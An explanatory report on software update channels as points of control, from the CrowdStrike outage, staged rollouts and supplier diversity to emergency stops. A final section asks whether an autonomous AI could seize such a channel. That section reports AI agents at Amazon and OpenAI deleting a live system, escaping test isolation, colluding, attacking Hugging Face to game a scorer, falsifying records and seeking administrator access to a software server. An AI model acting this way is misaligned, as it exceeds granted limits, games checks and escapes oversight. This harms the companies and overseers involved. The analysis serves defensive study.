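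CrowdStrike checked such files with a program before release, but the program was also written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 items, so it passed the file. The company released the file to everyone because it trusted this check, had tested the rule type in March and had sent out several rules of that type without trouble.

CrowdStrike sent out the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, it reached the 8.5 million computers that crashed, an average of more than 100,000 a minute. If CrowdStrike had sent it first to 1% of them and waited even an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed.

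The withdrawal protected computers that connected later. Tokar (2026) points out in *The 21st Field* that CrowdStrike delivered the file for 78 minutes, but the outage lasted longer. The sensor, which loads early when Windows starts, had already saved the file to each affected computer's disk, so many computers crashed at every restart before they could fetch the corrected file. Technicians generally had to start each computer in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand.

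By 29 July about 99% of the usual number of sensors were online again, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation. Microsoft observed that organisations with recent restore points (saved copies of a working setup) recovered sooner. The failure was therefore almost entirely reversible, but only through a lot of manual work.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and began releasing detection files in stages too. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes further changes. A sensor that detects repeated crashes now automatically switches the computer into a safe mode. Customers can schedule updates later for critical machines than for test machines, or keep a computer on a particular version of the detection files.

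Under *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft now requires security companies in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. It also introduced quick machine recovery, which lets it send a repair to computers that can no longer start. At launch the feature was on by default for home users, but companies had to enable it. Businesses suffered most in the 2024 failure, so the feature's value in a similar one would depend on how many administrators had switched it on.

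The slowest change has been moving security products out of the kernel, where one error can stop the whole computer. Microsoft announced in *What's next* on 17 November 2026 that a Windows platform for this purpose was generally available. CrowdStrike plans to support it in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. However, Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, described the platform as a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, so Falcon will probably keep some code in the kernel. For now, the staged releases and automatic recovery do more than the new platform to prevent a repeat.

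### What stages miss

Staged rollouts catch only faults that appear during the rollout, as the CrowdStrike failure also shows. The sensor version with the mismatch passed the company's usual stages in February 2024 because no rule used the 21st item until almost five months later. A malicious update can pass too if it behaves normally at first. The SolarWinds code went unnoticed on customers' networks for months.

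Staged rollouts protect much better against mistakes than against a takeover, because an intruder might gain control of the stages. Makers sometimes need to send a fix to everyone at once, so a release system may well have a setting that skips the stages. An intruder with the release manager's access, whether a person or an autonomous AI, might be able to use that setting too. The intruder might also control the system that collects the health reports, and then the maker could not rely on them.

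CrowdStrike's new customer schedules have a similar weakness. Customers set them through CrowdStrike's own platform, so the schedules should protect well against another faulty file but perhaps not against someone who had taken over the platform.

The stages would offer more protection if skipping them required approval from a second person using a separate system. Devices could also impose the wait themselves, as with the random delay that *Delay Makes a Difference* proposes for electricity meters. A malicious update could remove the wait for later updates, but the wait would still apply to the malicious update itself.

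Commands often aren't released in stages, since someone who has lost a phone wants to lock it immediately. CISA wants software makers to stage configuration changes as well as new code, which covers files like the one CrowdStrike sent. But its guide is about deploying software, not about an administrator's command to erase a fleet of devices.

Staging could work well for mass commands. If Stryker's console had sent its wipe commands in the same four stages as the example above, the first stage would have erased about 400 of the 40,000 laptops. Hundreds of laptops going offline at once would have been an obvious reason to stop, provided the intruders could not switch the stages off.

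### Urgent security fixes

A staged rollout leaves most of a fleet on the old version for a while, which is dangerous if the update repairs a flaw that attackers can use. CISA warns that attackers study security fixes to work out what was wrong, so the copies a maker sends to the first 1% of devices may show them how to break into the other 99%. In the fleet of one million, 900,000 devices would lack the fix for two days after its release.

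Delaying a fix by two days can now give attackers enough time to exploit a flaw. According to *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026), attackers had used 91% of the flaws in one group within 48 hours, and the fastest took 35 minutes. The group included only flaws that attackers did exploit and that had published demonstration code, so the figure doesn't apply to every flaw, but these are the flaws for which a quick fix matters most.

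The number of fixes has also risen sharply as AI systems have become better at finding flaws. CrowdStrike counted 415 flaws in Microsoft's monthly security release for August 2026, 972 in September's and 1,413 in October's. A maker that has to repair three times as many flaws has less time to test each repair, and each extra change could break something.

The US government has responded with shorter deadlines. In June 2026, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly but allowed them to defer less serious ones (CISA, 2026). According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA linked the order to AI's effect on the number of known flaws and the time available to fix them.

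An agency now has to consider whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it would give them. Depending on the answers, the agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to patch the flaw, or can wait for the system's next upgrade. According to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), agencies previously had 14 to 21 days in most cases to patch flaws that attackers were already using. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the new rules fully. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, will require matching rules from the same date.

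*US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that an agency can disable the vulnerable system or take it off the internet instead of installing a fix within the three-day limit. This gives the agency time to try the fix in a staged rollout, but only if it can do without the system or its connection for a few days.

Customers often add more delay than the maker's staged release does. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that the median time to install a fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers. A customer that takes six weeks to install an update gains little if the maker skips a three-day rollout. The maker's pace matters much more for phones and other devices that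 install updates automatically.

### Choosing between speed and caution

A rough calculation can help a maker decide whether to send an urgent fix to everyone at once. Suppose one update in 1,000 has a fault that disables devices within an hour. In the fleet of one million, waiting a day after the first stage would protect the other 990,000 devices from a faulty update, which averages to 990 devices saved per update. The wait would also leave those 990,000 devices without the fix for another day. If attackers would break into more than one in 1,000 of them during that day, releasing the fix immediately does less harm on average, assuming a break-in is as bad as a failure.

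That assumption often doesn't hold. If a failed device needs a technician's visit and costs ten times as much to fix as a break-in, waiting makes sense as long as attackers would reach fewer than one device in 100. The average also doesn't show whether the harm is spread out or comes all at once. A maker can probably cope with 990 failures after each of 1,000 updates, but not with 990,000 in one morning.

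A maker could wait an hour between stages instead of a day. The whole fleet would then have the fix after three hours, and the maker could still catch a fault as obvious as CrowdStrike's. CISA leaves the pace to each maker but suggests treating urgent security fixes differently from routine updates. It discourages customers from staying on old versions for safety, because they would miss security fixes. It would also prefer that makers improve their release process rather than slow it down.

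A maker can also limit what its fastest updates can break. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* explains how the company does this for Defender, its security product. Monthly updates may change code in the kernel, so Microsoft spends weeks testing them before releasing them in stages, starting with its own employees' computers. Updates that help Defender recognise new attacks can go out several times a day. Microsoft releases these in stages too, but more quickly, and keeps them out of the kernel so that a mistake is unlikely to crash the computer.

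CrowdStrike's fast channel in 2024 lacked that restriction, because its files went to a program that ran partly in the kernel. Microsoft's approach is harder to copy on a simple heating controller, whose firmware may be a single file that the maker replaces whole. A small fix can then break as much as a large one, and the maker can control the risk only through testing and the pace of release.

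## Spreading control among makers, operators and owners

Testing and staged releases leave every decision with the maker, so an intruder who takes over the maker's systems may be able to make those decisions. Dividing control among several parties would give such an intruder less power. People call this decentralization, but the word covers four different arrangements.

A buyer can use several suppliers, so that no single maker can reach the whole fleet. A maker can run separate regional systems, each serving part of its fleet. An operator or owner can have a local veto, which lets them refuse, delay or cut off what the central system sends. A device can also have physical limits that no software can override, such as a valve that opens at a certain pressure.

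| Arrangement | Tests it improves | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Reach | The suppliers share a component or an update platform |
| Separate regional systems | Reach | All the regions accept the same signing key, or the same staff run them |
| Local veto | Consent, and speed if the operator delays updates | The operator approves everything, or the veto depends on the maker's own software |
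| Physical limits | Authority, speed or reversibility, depending on the limit | Somebody alters the hardware |

A maker can limit the reach of an intrusion by dividing its fleet among regional update servers with separate keys and logins. With ten servers, an intruder in one reaches a tenth of the devices, but the division achieves little if one administrator's login works on all ten. The maker also has to release every security fix ten times, and some regions may fall behind. In the Viasat attack, a partition of this general kind probably kept the damage to one group of customers.

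### The monoculture argument

The case for several suppliers owes much to a 2003 paper about Microsoft Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued roughly as follows:

1. Modern societies can't function without networked computers.
2. Nearly all of these computers run the same operating system. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002.
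3. Identical computers have identical flaws, so an attack that works on one works on the rest and can spread from machine to machine.
4. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns but not against such an attack, because it reaches the spares too.
5. Users don't install repairs in time. The fix for the flaw used by Slammer, a fast-spreading worm, was already six months old when Slammer struck.
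6. Critical industries and governments should therefore run no operating system on more than half of their computers.

The paper's publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft during its American antitrust case. Daniel Geer lost his job at a security consultancy afterwards, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

The fifth premise has weakened since 2003, because many computers now install updates automatically. But automatic updating also created a danger that Geer and his co-authors barely considered. They distinguished attacks that spread across ordinary computers from attacks on unique, indispensable systems, which they thought a country could protect by concentrating people and money on them. A large maker's update server is a unique system that also reaches millions of ordinary devices, so someone who controls it can attack those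 devices without a worm.

The proposed limit of one half would help less than the paper suggests, because an attack that stopped half the computers in a country's hospitals would still be a disaster.

### Replies to the argument

Dave Aucsmith, a security specialist at Microsoft, replied to Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) that variety costs money. Airlines buy few types of aircraft to make maintenance cheaper, even though a design fault could ground the whole fleet.

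Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later found weaknesses in their argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible targets, partly because of these differences. He also thought experts could protect one system better than less expert staff could protect two.

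His point about differences between computers is much weaker for update channels. Companies set up their firewalls and antivirus programs to let genuine updates through, and CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers in many kinds of networks.

The same problem affects a proposal to vary identical programs automatically. Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code, so that an attack written for one computer might fail on another. Birman and Schneider considered a monoculture with this kind of automated variety a sensible defence in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). Scrambling makes flaws harder to exploit, but every scrambled copy still installs the maker's updates.

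A more serious objection to buying from several suppliers is that their products often contain the same parts, a point Denmark's civil resilience agency raised about buses. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), a study of construction software, found that 95.2% of the projects with known flaws in borrowed components used at least one of the same 20 families of components. *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (2018) concludes that a single flaw is likely to affect products from different vendors. It adds that compatibility limits the choice of products, since one of the most widely used industrial control programs ran only on Windows.

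Variety still helps when systems share parts, but it helps less. *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a study of 11 operating systems over 15 years. Many flaws appeared in more than one system, but larger groups of systems had fewer flaws common to every member.

When products share a flaw, the first supplier to patch it may expose the others' customers, because attackers can study the patch. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *The Attack of the Clones*, found 80 flaws in code that two applications shared. The second patch typically came 11 days after the first, and in the worst case 118 days after. Customers also installed the patches at different rates. One flaw affected both Adobe's Flash Player and Reader, and the Reader patch took 152 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers, according to *Impact of Shared Code on Vulnerability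 Patching* (Dumitraș, 2015).

A second or third supplier may also be less secure than the first. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) simulated attacks on networks with different mixtures of software. Variety didn't always make the network safer, because the result depended heavily on how many flaws each version had. Treating the flaws in different versions as independent also made attacks look harder than they were. The simulations show that a buyer can become less secure by adding a careless supplier, though they don't show that small suppliers are careless.

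Even if all the suppliers are equally secure, using more of them creates more places to break in. Suppose that each bus maker has a 1% chance of losing control of its update channel in a given period, and that these events are independent. A city that buys all its buses from one maker has a 1% chance of losing the whole fleet. If four makers each supply a quarter, the chance that at least one loses control is

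1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039,

or about 3.9%, while the chance that all four do is one in 100 million. On average the city loses 1% of its buses either way. If the four makers were weaker and each had a 3% chance, the average loss would triple, and the chance of losing at least a quarter of the fleet would rise to about 11.5%.

Splitting control among several suppliers therefore makes failures more frequent but smaller, in place of a rare disaster. This is usually a good trade for public transport, because a city that loses a quarter of its buses can still run a reduced timetable. It is a bad trade if the suppliers are much weaker than a single supplier would be, or are likely to fail together.

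### What a local veto can do

An operator can use a local veto without understanding the update. Ruter, for example, could refuse one that had already disabled buses elsewhere. But this depends on some operators installing the update before others, because if they all wait a week, they will all discover a fault on the same day.

Householders can't be expected to follow news about the firmware in their light bulbs, so Miettinen and colleagues propose leaving this to a program called the Guardian, which runs on the home's internet gateway. The Guardian keeps a list of the household's devices, looks for updates and records the reason for each one. It downloads the updates that the household's rules allow and checks that they are genuine. It then sends each file to the device with an authentication code made with a key that only the Guardian and that device share. The device checks this code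 instead of the maker's signature.

A thief with the maker's signing key could not update such a device directly. The Guardian might still approve the thief's file, because the signature would be valid, but it could also wait or follow outside advice to refuse. The design would also help if the maker went out of business, because the Guardian could approve a repair from someone else.

However, whoever controls the Guardian can change the software on every device in the home. Miettinen and his co-authors would let households hire a service provider to run it, and many households probably would. A provider that managed a million Guardians would be a new single point of control over devices from many makers. The design also needs the makers' cooperation. The researchers expect leading brands to insist on controlling their own updates, so they aim the design at makers of cheap devices.

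### Updates with and without automatic installation

The main drawback of a veto is that owners who refuse or forget updates keep known flaws. Nappa and colleagues tracked repairs for 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs on 8.4 million Windows computers over five years. Repairs typically took 45 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers, and 18 days to reach half of those belonging to security analysts, who know the risks. Google's Chrome browser was the only program whose repairs reached 90% of vulnerable computers for more than nine in ten groups of flaws. Every version of Chrome in the study updated itself automatically.

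These figures are more than a decade old, and Chrome may have differed from the other programs in other ways. But evidence from other devices supports the same conclusion. *Characterising attacks targeting low-cost routers* (2020) estimated that more than two million MikroTik routers were still vulnerable to most of their 22 known flaws, although an update would have fixed all 22.

Cars show a similar pattern. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024) reports that 69% of the passenger vehicles recalled in 2018 were repaired within 15 months of the repair becoming available. Officials at NHTSA, the US road safety agency, told GAO that recalls with an over-the-air remedy have "very high completion rates" because owners have to do so little. They gave no figure, and NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* warns against comparing different recalls, since parts shortages delay some. Still, over-the-air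 repairs spare owners a visit to the dealer, and GAO found that inconvenience is one of the main reasons owners put repairs off.

A remote update channel helps only if somebody uses it. *Watching the Weak Link into Your Home* (2020) followed the routers of ten western European households for a year. Their internet providers could have installed updates remotely, but the researchers never saw one do so. Two owners updated their routers themselves, after 4 and 20 days, while another router had still not been fixed after ten months. The sample was tiny and drawn from people the researchers knew.

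Updates may also leave old flaws in place. *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (2022) found that makers often sent out software that was already out of date. *AutoFirm* (2024) found that more than 40% of the third-party software components in the device firmware it examined had never been updated. An owner who lets a device install such firmware automatically gives the maker control over it and gets little security in return.

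Automatic installation is also dangerous when the update is malicious. Zujkowski (2026) weighs this risk against the risk of waiting to install updates. Almost 29% of the flaws that attackers were known to have used in 2025 came under attack on or before the day they were published, but attackers also published more than 454,000 malicious packages that year in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software.

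For most household devices, the better default is to install updates automatically but let owners delay them. Few owners will do so, so most devices will get their fixes promptly. An operator with trained staff and important equipment has more reason to approve each update itself, provided someone is responsible for approving them within a few days.

### Limits that no software can override

A veto fails if the operator approves a bad update, but a physical limit still works. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software instead of physical limits to prevent overdoses. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of software errors. An earlier model had separate circuits and mechanical locks that prevented an overdose even if the software failed.

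A signing key lets its holder choose what software a device runs, but software can't override a purely physical limit. Such a limit holds even after the maker has lost every key, whether the intruder is a person or an autonomous AI, however capable. The attackers who disabled protection relays at two Polish energy sites could not have disabled an ordinary fuse over the network.

Slow switching is one such limit, if the designer builds it into the hardware. New firmware could remove the random delay proposed for electricity meters if the delay were part of the firmware, but it could not remove a simple timing circuit between the processor and the switch. Someone would then have to visit the meter to change the length of the delay.

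An attack is easier to reverse when staff can operate the equipment by hand. In December 2015 intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged equipment the companies needed for remote control. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours.

That recovery depended on having people who knew the equipment and could reach it. A company with 5,000 unstaffed sites and 100 technicians who can each visit four a day would need twelve and a half days to reach every site. Companies often install remote control so that they can employ fewer technicians, which makes manual recovery slower.

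A device can also keep recovery software in memory that its normal software can't rewrite. Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's operating system, have a protected start-up program that can load a fresh system from a USB stick, so malicious software can't easily make the laptop permanently useless. The program accepts only systems signed by Google. If someone stole Google's signing key, the program would still run, but it would also accept forged systems signed with that key.

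A complete copy of the original software in read-only memory avoids this weakness, because the device can start it without checking a signature. The copy will contain every flaw found since the device was made, so an operator would have to keep the device offline until someone installed a sound version and a new key. This may be good enough for a heating controller that only has to keep a house warm.

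However, the maker can't correct any of these limits remotely either. John Vangelov said at the National Academies workshop that mechanics had to replace faulty parts in 1980s cars partly because some controllers kept their software in memory that nobody could rewrite. Designers should therefore restrict permanent limits to simple functions they can get right the first time, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum time between switching operations.

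### The case for central power

People who respond to attacks usually want more central control, because they need to reach every affected device quickly. Central control let Stellantis correct its faulty Jeep update remotely and let Kaseya shut down its own cloud servers, though not its customers' servers.

One data-centre operator's experience with network cards, which connect its servers, gives some measure of the benefit. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports that new firmware used to take more than 60 days to reach 90% of the cards, because it waited for routine maintenance. A central program that chose which machines to update, and when, cut the whole rollout to under four weeks. Because the operator had also designed the card, it could repair a memory fault and test the new firmware in about five weeks, whereas faults in other companies' cards had typically taken around five months.

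This is good evidence that central control makes repairs faster within one company. The company owned the machines, wrote the firmware and bore the cost of any mistake. A maker that updates a million devices owned by other people has the same power but bears much less of the cost of its mistakes.

Even Geer and colleagues acknowledged that someone might want Microsoft at the head of a "command structure" when security was bad enough. They answered mainly with the economic argument that competition would lower prices and encourage new products. That leaves the security question open, since systems from many small suppliers might be harder to attack all at once but also harder to repair.

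### The emergency-stop dilemma

An emergency stop is the most extreme form of central power. Responders want it to be fast, reach every device and need few approvals, but those properties also make it a single point of control. The danger depends on what the command stops.

| What it stops | When responders need it | What happens if an intruder uses it |
|---|---|---|
| New updates and settings | A bad update is spreading | Devices keep working but miss security fixes |
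| Contact with the maker | Someone has taken over the maker's systems | Owners lose remote functions, and reconnecting may require visits |
| The device itself | Compromised devices are doing harm | Everyone loses what the devices provide, such as heat or transport |

A maker can safely let one employee halt updates, because a false alarm does little harm. Stopping the devices themselves should require several organisations to agree. The stop could also expire after a few hours unless those organisations renewed it. If the devices enforced this limit themselves, an intruder would have to keep control of the system to keep the fleet switched off.

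A compromised device may also ignore the stop command. If the ordinary firmware handles the command, malicious firmware can leave that function out, so the command would work on every healthy device but might fail on the ones responders most need to stop. A separate hardware timer could instead restart the device into its protected recovery software unless a server regularly sent signed permission to continue. But then anyone who could block that permission could restart the whole fleet.

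A mobile operator can block traffic on its network without relying on the device, as Sprint did in 2015 to protect vulnerable Jeeps. Sprint could cut the cars off but could not change their software, so an intruder in its systems would have gained much less than one in the carmaker's.

Warnings could also come from a central source, with each operator deciding whether to disconnect its own equipment. Kaseya's appeal to its customers worked this way and protected many businesses over a weekend, but the attack on Viasat's modems did most of its damage within an hour. A warning is useful against an attack that quick only if operators have already set up their equipment to disconnect automatically and keep working offline.

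## Could an autonomous AI seize an update channel?

Automatic disconnection offers some protection against any fast intruder. In most of the known cases the intruders were people, but some researchers think an autonomous AI could seize an update or command channel too. The argument has five premises:

1. Some channels reach enough devices to matter.
2. An AI could gain authority over one, either by breaking in or through access that people gave it for its work.
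3. Some AI would try.
4. It could act before people responded.
5. The result would be lasting control, not only disruption.

The first four premises are enough for a serious outage, but a takeover needs all five. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against treating such steps as one, because evidence for one doesn't automatically support the rest. If each premise is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

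### Who makes the argument

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, gives one of the fuller versions of this scenario. It warns that millions of robots, a term it uses broadly to include self-driving cars, drones, and household and business machines, may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary that uses AI. Its main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, combined with robots that move freely, handle objects and have enough computing power to run the AI on board.

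In most of their scenarios, the adversary is a government, group or individual using AI as a tool. An AI acting for itself is only one possibility, and they don't estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

They also expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practice for computer-controlled machines could mitigate those risks "if properly applied". The unused signature checks at Polish wind and solar farms showed that this condition is hard to meet.

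Vermeer and his co-authors would give each robot only the abilities its job requires, because a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. The rules they suggest considering include having robots take updates only while at rest and connected by wire to an authorised charging station, and ignore wireless signals from anyone but an authorised controller. Another rule would have a failing robot shut down in a way that protects people first and critical infrastructure second.

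The rule about wired updates would stop strangers from interfering with an update over the air, and it would let owners avoid an update by leaving a robot unplugged. It would do less against someone who controlled the maker's systems, since the charging stations would presumably get their software from those systems. The suggested wireless link for authorised human controllers would also be a single point of control if one organisation held the access for a whole fleet.

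Vermeer and colleagues think there is still time to build such protections into robots, because the industry is young. Other industries added network connections to equipment that was already old. This is a good reason to act early on humanoid robots, but it doesn't help with the cars, meters and inverters already in use.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a shorter and more alarming version, in which somebody releases a capable AI without safeguards and it hacks robots to gain a foothold in the physical world. The paper covers the hacking in a single step and doesn't explain how the AI would take over so many machines or keep control of them, which is most of what the argument has to establish.

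### Channels with enough reach

Some channels reach many devices, such as Apple's for the iPhone and the management systems that attackers used at Viasat and Stryker. How many devices an AI would need to reach, and of what kinds, depends on its goal. An AI trying to extort money from a company might need only that company's laptops, while one trying to dominate a country would need many kinds of equipment at once.

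No single channel reaches all of that equipment, because fleets differ in their signing keys, networks and update schedules. To gain broad control, an AI would have to get through many different safeguards and then keep control of every channel it had taken. Vermeer and colleagues answer that many robots might share one flaw. This is possible, since products from different makers often share components, but a shared flaw would not give the AI a single channel to all of them.

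AI may be making organisations more alike in the software they depend on. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of AI in critical infrastructure for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It counts update channels as part of the AI supply chain, along with training data, models and cloud services. If several electricity and water companies rely on the same AI model, a compromised update to that model could affect all of them, even if they have no other equipment in common.

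One example from Thapa and colleagues is an AI assistant that helps a grid operator's engineers diagnose faults. Somebody tampers with an update to the assistant, which then recommends an unsafe but plausible step, and an engineer under pressure follows the advice. The engineer could have refused, so this channel has less authority than one that delivers firmware. Its reach could be wider, though, and an engineer who has had good advice from the assistant for a year may not check it carefully. Thapa and colleagues recommend giving such systems limited permissions, a way to undo their actions, and a person who approves important steps.

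### Gaining authority by breaking in

AI systems have become much better at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The model later found the attack on HAWK.

AI agents are better at some of the skills needed to seize an update channel than at others. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes agents that complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. Finding software flaws is one such task. The agents did much worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of what an opponent would do, all of which an intruder needs to hold a channel for long.

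A campaign against open-source software that began in late February 2026 gives some idea of what AI can do outside a test. The account behind it, hackerbot-claw, described itself as an autonomous security research agent. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, calls the campaign autonomous and reports that it compromised several high-profile projects. SC Media puts the number at half a dozen or more, including projects from Microsoft and the security company Aqua Security.

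The campaign matters here because it targeted the automated systems that build and test software, the same stage of the update channel where the SolarWinds intruders hid their code. But the account's description of itself doesn't prove that nobody was directing it, and the compromised projects and risk of stolen credentials described in the advisory are well short of control over a fleet of devices.

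The campaign also supports RAND's view of existing security practice. According to Robinson, the attacks relied on weak settings rather than software flaws, and projects with standard controls were much less exposed. SC Media lists the software company Datadog among the victims, but Datadog says the campaign confirmed that its existing defences worked. AI is also helping defenders. Datadog uses it to look for malicious code among the nearly 10,000 proposed changes it receives each week.

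Human intruders have already broken into SolarWinds' build system, Viasat's management network and Stryker's console. This makes the second premise easier to believe, since a sufficiently capable AI could presumably do the same. But sceptics can ask why, if human attackers have had these openings for years, nobody has used a maker's channel to take over a large fleet and keep it.

Human intruders may have stopped partly because spies want to stay hidden, criminals want to be paid, and governments fear retaliation. An AI might have none of these reasons. Skilled intruders are also scarce, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of an AI. The other part of the explanation is that holding a fleet is hard, and it would be hard for an AI too.

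Present evidence suggests that AI mainly makes attempts easier and more frequent, which puts poorly protected channels at risk first. An AI that could forge signatures would be the exception, and the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make that possibility harder to dismiss.

### Gaining authority through ordinary work

An AI may not need to break into an update channel to seize it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes two ways people could lose control of an AI. In one, an agent escapes from the system it runs on and gathers resources for itself, which, according to the paper, current systems have not fully shown they can do. In the other, an organisation gives an agent legitimate access and the agent goes beyond what anyone intended. The paper treats the second as the more pressing danger because it requires only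 abilities that AI systems already have.

In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud computing business was reportedly given a routine bug to fix and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the system customers were using. The service was down for 13 hours. The agent was trying to do its job and gained nothing from the outage, so the incident is evidence that an agent can have enough access to take down a live service, but not that it would try to seize control.

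AI companies already give their agents a great deal of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to a summary by the law firm Akerman, METR saw none of the four impose strict, universal limits on what agents could do, or require a person to review all of the agents' work. One company gave its agents separate logins with tailored limits.

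These agents also write much of the companies' software. METR found that they were already doing significant engineering work there in early 2026.

If device makers work the way AI companies do, an AI will soon write much of the firmware in cars and meters, or already does. The AI wouldn't control the update channel as long as people or separate systems build, sign and release the software. A maker that let one AI system do all of these jobs would remove that protection, and the AI wouldn't need to break in. Little public evidence shows how much of this work device makers have given to AI, but they are probably well behind AI companies.

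Formal separation may also weaken over time. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists, report that people check an agent's work less carefully as the agent proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. A release manager who has approved 500 sound updates from an AI may not read the next one closely. The maker would then lose most of the benefit of requiring the manager's signature, even though the signature would still be genuine.

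### Whether an AI would try

The best evidence of how AI agents behave comes from July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to its servers.

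Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked the company mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it.

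The incident also involved a software distribution system, which makes it even more relevant to update channels. OpenAI's agents installed software from a server, and some agents tried, without being instructed to, to make it deliver altered programs. Some agents later gained administrator access to the server. METR never saw them deliver altered programs, but it thought this access would have made doing so straightforward. The server supplied only OpenAI's own agents, not the public's devices, so its reach was small.

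Their aims were narrow, however. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. About 7% of the agent records that METR examined contained falsified entries, but the falsified entries it saw were small tests, and the agents were usually trying to fool the scorer. When many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. An agent that only wants to pass a test has little reason to keep control of a fleet of devices for years.

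This fits METR's findings from the months before. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, but METR knew of none that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The July incident was far larger than anything in that earlier evidence, but it also arose from an attempt to finish a task.

The inquiry was limited because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records, and looked at events only up to 13 July. The attacking agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that date. One investigator wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, in their personal view, the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

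An AI could cause harm without hostility or a long-term plan. For example, an agent could conceivably take over an update server because that was the quickest way to finish its work. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that resources, continued operation and freedom of action could help a system reach many different goals, so it might seek them without valuing them in themselves. They add that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power.

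The premise also requires only that *some* AI would try, which is easier to satisfy when companies run so many. Suppose that each of a million separate runs has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attempt. The chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. The figures are invented, and real runs aren't independent, because copies of one model tend to behave alike and, as in July, may draw each other in. Attempts may therefore be rarer than this suggests but involve hundreds of agents at once.

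A person could also tell an AI to seize an update channel. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that one person releasing a capable agent without safeguards is enough. Many people already attack management systems for money or for governments, so this may be the most likely way for the third premise to come true.

### Acting before people respond

Once an intruder controls a channel, the speed of the attack depends mostly on the channel. The Viasat and CrowdStrike outages both spread in well under two hours without an AI. An AI could make a greater difference beforehand, by shortening the weeks or months that human intruders spend finding their way through a network.

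The Hugging Face attack was slower than one might expect from an AI. The agents began exchanging messages on 8 July, hundreds of them turned to the attack on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. People had several days to notice. METR was not asked to examine OpenAI's safeguards, so its report doesn't explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

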